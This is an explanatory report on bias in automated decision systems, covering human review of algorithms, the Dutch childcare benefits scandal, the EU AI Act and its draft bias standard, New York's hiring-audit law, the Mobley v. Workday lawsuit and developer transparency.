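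People followed the AI closely in one experiment and mostly didn't in the other, possibly because the tasks differed. Wilson's candidates were almost interchangeable, and the participants didn't know the AI was biased. The professionals in the other experiment saw real differences between applicants and had been told how the AI worked. The AI's bias affected the final decisions in both experiments.

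### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Green argues that such failures make oversight rules harmful as well as ineffective, because the rules let governments adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If scores do change sentences, the court should have asked whether they were accurate and fair enough to use.

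He also argues that these rules shift blame from the people who choose a system to the staff who operate it. Detroit police arrested a black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

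The operators could still have investigated properly, so they deserve some of the blame. Green argues that better operators wouldn't have made this a good system to buy. He wants agencies to publish their reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and to get public approval before they start. Public approval could also make a bad system look safe, so his proposal depends heavily on the quality of that evidence.

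### Reviews that work better

Green accepts that better design may improve review. Staff at a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In some experiments, people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its advice and could then compare the two.

Recruiters who searched for candidates without AI produced lists that were fairer in terms of gender than the AI's, especially when they deliberated more. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. This is the reverse of deciding first and seeing the advice afterwards, so there may be no single best order. But in both arrangements the person does part of the work instead of just approving a finished answer.

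The German research institute HIIG concluded from a case study of lending that some cases also need human judgement because the records are ambiguous. A loan officer can ask why an applicant's income fell last year, but a model given only the record of the fall can't. This supports giving people the cases where they can find out something new, rather than having them glance at every case.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear rules for overriding a system, data that shows reviewers their own performance and biases, and continuous monitoring of the final decisions. These address what the professionals said they lacked, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't test them. Its best evidence is still that a fairer AI led to decisions that were fairer between men and women.

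### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits and checks for fraud, used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of errors. Each month, the 100 applications with the highest scores went to an official for review, according to the data protection authority's decision (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). From at least March 2016 to October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch, and not being Dutch could raise the score.

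Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the officials reviewing applications couldn't see why one had scored highly. They therefore had no way to notice that nationality had contributed to the score. Their review also came too late to prevent some of the harm, because the tax authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone.

The officials' employer, the tax authority, also had a reason to find fraud, because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. It could reclaim every payment over a missing signature, and officials could label parents as fraudsters however small the error. If a parent with this label owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments.

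Tens of thousands of parents and children were harmed. Some families lost their homes, and some parents became ill or divorced. People with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered especially badly. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

The model can't account for most of these cases. Even if it had selected 100 different families every month for seven years, the total would be only 8,400. Amnesty International blames harsh rules and officials who ignored warnings, as well as the model.

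The bias predated the software. The finance minister said the tax authority had added the nationality indicator because of what its staff had found in earlier checks. Staff also searched by nationality themselves. In 2014, after a report of possible fraud, they requested data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. Separately, the tax authority kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and an internal investigation found that staff had been told to treat nationality and appearance as signs of risk (WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)). Human review was unlikely to correct a prejudice that the reviewers' own organisation had taught them.

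For years, the parents got the blame. The government took responsibility only in January 2021, when it resigned. That November, the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data, including the one in the model. A fine of €3.7 million for the blacklist followed in 2022, according to DutchNews (2022). Unlike in Detroit, where front-line staff were punished, the consequences here reached ministers, but they came after the harm and did nothing to make the reviews work.

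### When is review worth having?

Suppose a tool gets a share *w* of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions but also overturns a share *s* of the right ones. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*s*

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong decisions than she spoils right ones. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time and she corrects half of its errors, she removes five errors per 100 decisions, so she must spoil fewer than five of the 90 right decisions. If the tool is wrong only 2% of the time, she removes one error, and spoiling even one of the 98 right decisions cancels the gain. She therefore has to be more selective when the tool is more accurate. Extra information helps her tell the tool's errors from its correct decisions.

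Human review adds the reviewer's own bias when *c* or *s* differs between groups for no good reason, as with the imaginary judges who overruled a bail tool's release recommendations more often for black defendants. To find such a bias, an organisation would have to record every override, compare the groups, and have someone else recheck a sample of cases, including some where the reviewer agreed with the tool. Organisations can examine people as well as models, as Amsterdam did when it checked its welfare caseworkers and found that they had their own biases.

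If the reviewer has too little time, no explanation of the score or no real power to object, *c* and *s* will be close to zero. The decisions stay almost the same, but the organisation now has an employee to blame for them. It can test for this by adding cases with known errors to the reviewer's normal work, with safeguards so that no real applicant suffers. If she catches only two of 50, the organisation should fix the review or the tool before it tells anyone that a person checks every decision.

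## Who can see the evidence, and who is liable?

An employer that discovers its reviewers approve everything has little reason to tell anyone. Disclosure laws are meant to change this by making companies reveal how their systems treat people, and liability makes companies pay for harm. Disclosure has so far put little pressure on the people who could fix a system, partly because companies often decide whether the laws apply to them. Liability may work better, but the leading US case against a hiring-software vendor began in 2023, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

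### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include CV-sorting software and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the developer, whom the Act calls the provider, to do the following before selling such a system:

- identify the risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them to an acceptable level
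- examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them
- test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance
- write technical documentation that lets the authorities check all this.

The duty to examine data applies especially where outputs influence later inputs, as when a city trains next year's model on this year's hires. Providers may also use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias if they follow strict safeguards. This permission is closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues wanted than to the hard limits Balayn and Gürses proposed.

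Companies don't have to do any of this yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendments were published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The amendments also banned "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026.

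One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act sets broad goals, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of companies and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could also object to the amendments, since rejected applicants must wait another 16 months for its protections.

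Even then, most providers of hiring, credit, education and welfare systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside audit. A provider can also decide that its system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only performs "a narrow procedural task", but must record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and EU law counts predicting someone's performance at work as profiling. The city's inspector tool would therefore remain high-risk, but a program that only converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt.

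### A bias profile that applicants can't see

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano explains that a provider would first identify the groups at risk, starting from the protected traits listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would choose a measure of bias, justify the choice and set a tolerance before testing. The provider would record all of this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation.

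The city's hiring tool shows why it matters that a provider chooses its fairness measure before the test. The tool passes 60% of suitable men and 37.5% of suitable women, so it would fail if the provider had promised to keep true positive rates within 10 percentage points of each other. Its false positive rates are 10% for men and 5% for women, so it would pass if the provider had instead promised to keep those within 5 points. A provider that could choose after the test would have an obvious reason to choose false positive rates.

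Setting the measure first makes this harder, but developers test their products throughout development, so the company may already know which measure will make its tool look good when it writes the profile. An official would have to read the justification and ask why a hiring tool should be judged by the unsuitable people it lets through, when it does the most harm to the suitable applicants it rejects.

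There is a good case for this design, since no single measure of bias suits every use. The profile also creates the kind of record that supporters of the removal view want, because a company can't later deny what it chose. The draft puts the burden on the provider to prove that its system is acceptable. Keeping the profile confidential may encourage providers to look harder for bias, since they needn't worry that every problem they record will become public.

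Napolitano's main criticism is that the people affected won't see the profile. An applicant can ask for an explanation of a decision about her, but she has no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose, what biases it found or how large a gap it accepts. Outsiders would still have to find discrimination for themselves, as a campaign group did with Facebook's job adverts.

Her criticism is convincing, at least for the measure, the tolerance and the test results. Nobody could cheat a fraud detector by learning that it wrongly flags 8% of one group and 5% of another. A company may still have a good reason to hide its code, and a welfare agency may need to hide the signs its model uses to detect fraud.

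Another weakness of the draft is that it requires providers to test the data and the system's output but only recommends testing the real-world results. Amsterdam's welfare model passed its tests and then showed a new bias in the pilot, and testing outputs alone can't reveal whether recruiters overrule a tool more often for one group. The draft's scope is also odd. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, the standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification. If an employer's specification favours people who live near city hall, the employer may not regard the result as unwanted. The word "includes" leaves room for other bias, so the scope will depend on the final wording.

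### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced a disclosure law for hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit with impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

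The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 for black women and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the figure might help someone sue under another law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers for which they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such a tool. The title refers to this uncertainty, since outsiders can't tell a company that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

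Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60% can therefore conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

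This is a poor place to draw the line, because the recruiter may have followed the tool's recommendations, as participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues often did. Unlike a provider under the AI Act, the employer also doesn't have to record why it thinks the law doesn't apply. An employer whose audit goes badly therefore has a reason to decide it never needed one. The worst results are probably the least likely to be published, which makes the published audits a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

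Enforcement hasn't made up for this. The city relies mainly on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain. In December 2025, an audit by New York's State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received two complaints in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

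Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), so a violation that lasted a year could cost an employer more than $500,000. But the size of the fine matters little if the city rarely detects violations. If each case of non-compliance led to a fine of $100,000, the 32 companies would pay an average of about $3,000 each at the department's rate of detection, compared with about $53,000 at the auditors' rate.

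The law also puts pressure on employers, who often can't repair the tool. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, says that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor", though she adds that it probably depends on the vendor. An employer can demand a better tool or buy another one, but only the vendor can retrain the model.

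### Does a vendor answer for its clients' rejections?

*Mobley v. Workday* may change that. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers he had applied to. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that all of them rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection less than an hour later.

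Workday argued that US discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors like itself. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected part of this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She agreed that Workday wasn't acting as an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. But the law also covers employers' agents, and she ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

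Judge Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, but its clients don't. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. Lin called this "the very gap" that liability for agents is meant to close. She also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job, since employers could otherwise avoid the law by buying a program.

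The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. A company that supplies scores therefore can't avoid responsibility just because its client makes the final choice.

Lin's ruling decided only that Mobley's case could continue. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Mobley's remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages people by race, age or disability, whether or not anyone intended it. Discrimination law would do little about the engineer whom the landlords bribed to favour their training course, unless the course attracted mainly one race or sex.

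The plaintiffs need data to prove disparate impact, and a ruling on 29 May 2026 made that data much harder to get. They had asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests, but a magistrate judge refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday had said publicly that it tests for bias, but that didn't oblige it to disclose the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

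The plaintiffs also asked for data on people who had applied for jobs with Workday's clients. The judge found that Workday doesn't control this data, while some of the clients said the plaintiffs should get it from Workday. She encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement. The plaintiffs won access to reports on Workday's own workforce, because the company uses the same tools to hire its staff.

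The ruling on bias tests may discourage companies from repairing their systems. Workday's tests stayed secret partly because the company said it hadn't used them for business purposes or submitted them to a regulator. A vendor whose engineers use test results to improve a product may find it harder to keep them secret. Maatman and his co-authors, who advise employers, recommend putting lawyers in charge of bias tests. That protects the company but keeps the evidence from people who could use it in court. A duty to show tests to a regulator, like the one in the AI Act, would make such secrecy harder to justify.

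Workday has lost several other rulings since. On 22 June 2026, Lin let the plaintiffs' claims under California law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that this law makes a vendor directly liable for its own conduct, even if nobody shows that its client is liable. The law can also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly builds and runs the tools from its California headquarters. In July, Lin denied Workday an early appeal of a ruling that job applicants can bring age-based disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

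The plaintiffs now have to show that they can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to split that group up and to reject several wider ones, which the company says could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its reasons:

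- Each client decides whether to turn the AI features on and how to set them up.
- There is no evidence that most of the 15,000 were ever scored.
- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it.

The first point is serious, since a tool may have an adverse impact at one employer and not at another. The comparison of employers is weaker. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply, so the same outcomes would occur even if the tool had raised the rejection rate for older people from 80% to 90%. Workday is entitled to argue that evidence is missing, but it is missing partly because of who holds it. If the argument succeeds, a vendor could escape group lawsuits because its clients keep the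 data and its lawyers keep the tests.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If the group breaks up, each applicant will have to sue alone, and few could afford to do so over one lost job. If the group stays together, Workday will face claims large enough to give it and every other vendor a strong reason to look for bias.

### State laws and federal opposition

Several states have tried to make responsibility clearer. Rules from California's civil-rights regulator, in force since October 2025, confirm that existing discrimination law covers automated decisions. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count as evidence for or against them. An employer that wants credit for its tests in court would presumably have to reveal them. State lawmakers were considering further duties for employers and developers in July 2026, according to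 PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Mills reports that Connecticut went further in October 2026 by barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and gave people a chance to appeal decisions. The technology industry objected to the cost, and in August 2025 legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow time to revise it.

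In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's law in the order, arguing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. That depends on whether the different outcomes reflect real differences in qualifications or biased records.

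An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may make states more cautious. Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reports that civil-rights advocates fear federal policies will make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI. The EEOC plans to withdraw its guidelines on selection procedures, so enforcement of discrimination law will probably depend more on states and on private lawsuits like Mobley's.

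### How open are the developers of large models?

An employer that screens CVs with a chatbot depends on a developer it may know little about. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

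The average may have fallen partly because the researchers revised the index's questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But on average, developers still withheld more than half of what the researchers looked for. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and their models' effects on the public. Without information on training data, outsiders can't tell how much state media a model has learned from. xAI scored low even though it had already promised to publish Grok's system prompts, so one kind of disclosure may reveal little.

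A high score means that outsiders have more to examine, though they still need the skill and time to do it. It doesn't show that the model is fair. The earlier rise and later fall in scores suggest that developers respond to a public ranking when they want to, but that a ranking alone can't make them keep doing so.

### Who can act on what a company discloses?

Published results put pressure on a company if somebody who reads them can hurt it. Microsoft and IBM improved their face-analysis products quickly after researchers named them, probably because customers could compare those products with competitors'. But a job applicant who needs work can't easily avoid every employer with a poor impact ratio, so New York's summaries would help her little even if every employer published one.

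Access to the underlying records helps researchers find what a summary leaves out. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in individual jobs that pymetrics' overall figures did not show. But pymetrics agreed to share its records, and a company with worse results could have refused. Researchers also can't order anyone to change a model, and their findings may come years after applicants were rejected.

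A right to contest a decision gives some of that power to the person affected. It works best when she can see the mistake, such as a qualification left off her record or a debt she has already paid, but it works badly for bias across a group. The city's hiring tool rejects 82% of women and 70% of men, so a woman learns almost nothing from her own rejection about whether the tool is biased. Mobley was rejected more than 100 times before he sued, and he still needs other people's data to prove his case.

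Regulators can demand that data and impose penalties. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But New York's experience suggests that these penalties will have little effect if officials wait for complaints or read only the documents companies choose to write. Officials would need to test some systems themselves, including a sample of those that providers have declared not to be high-risk.

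The strongest results came where several kinds of pressure applied at once. Meta's settlement over housing adverts combined numerical targets, outside checks and a court's authority. Meta's correction was much weaker for job and credit adverts, where nobody could penalise the company for doing less.
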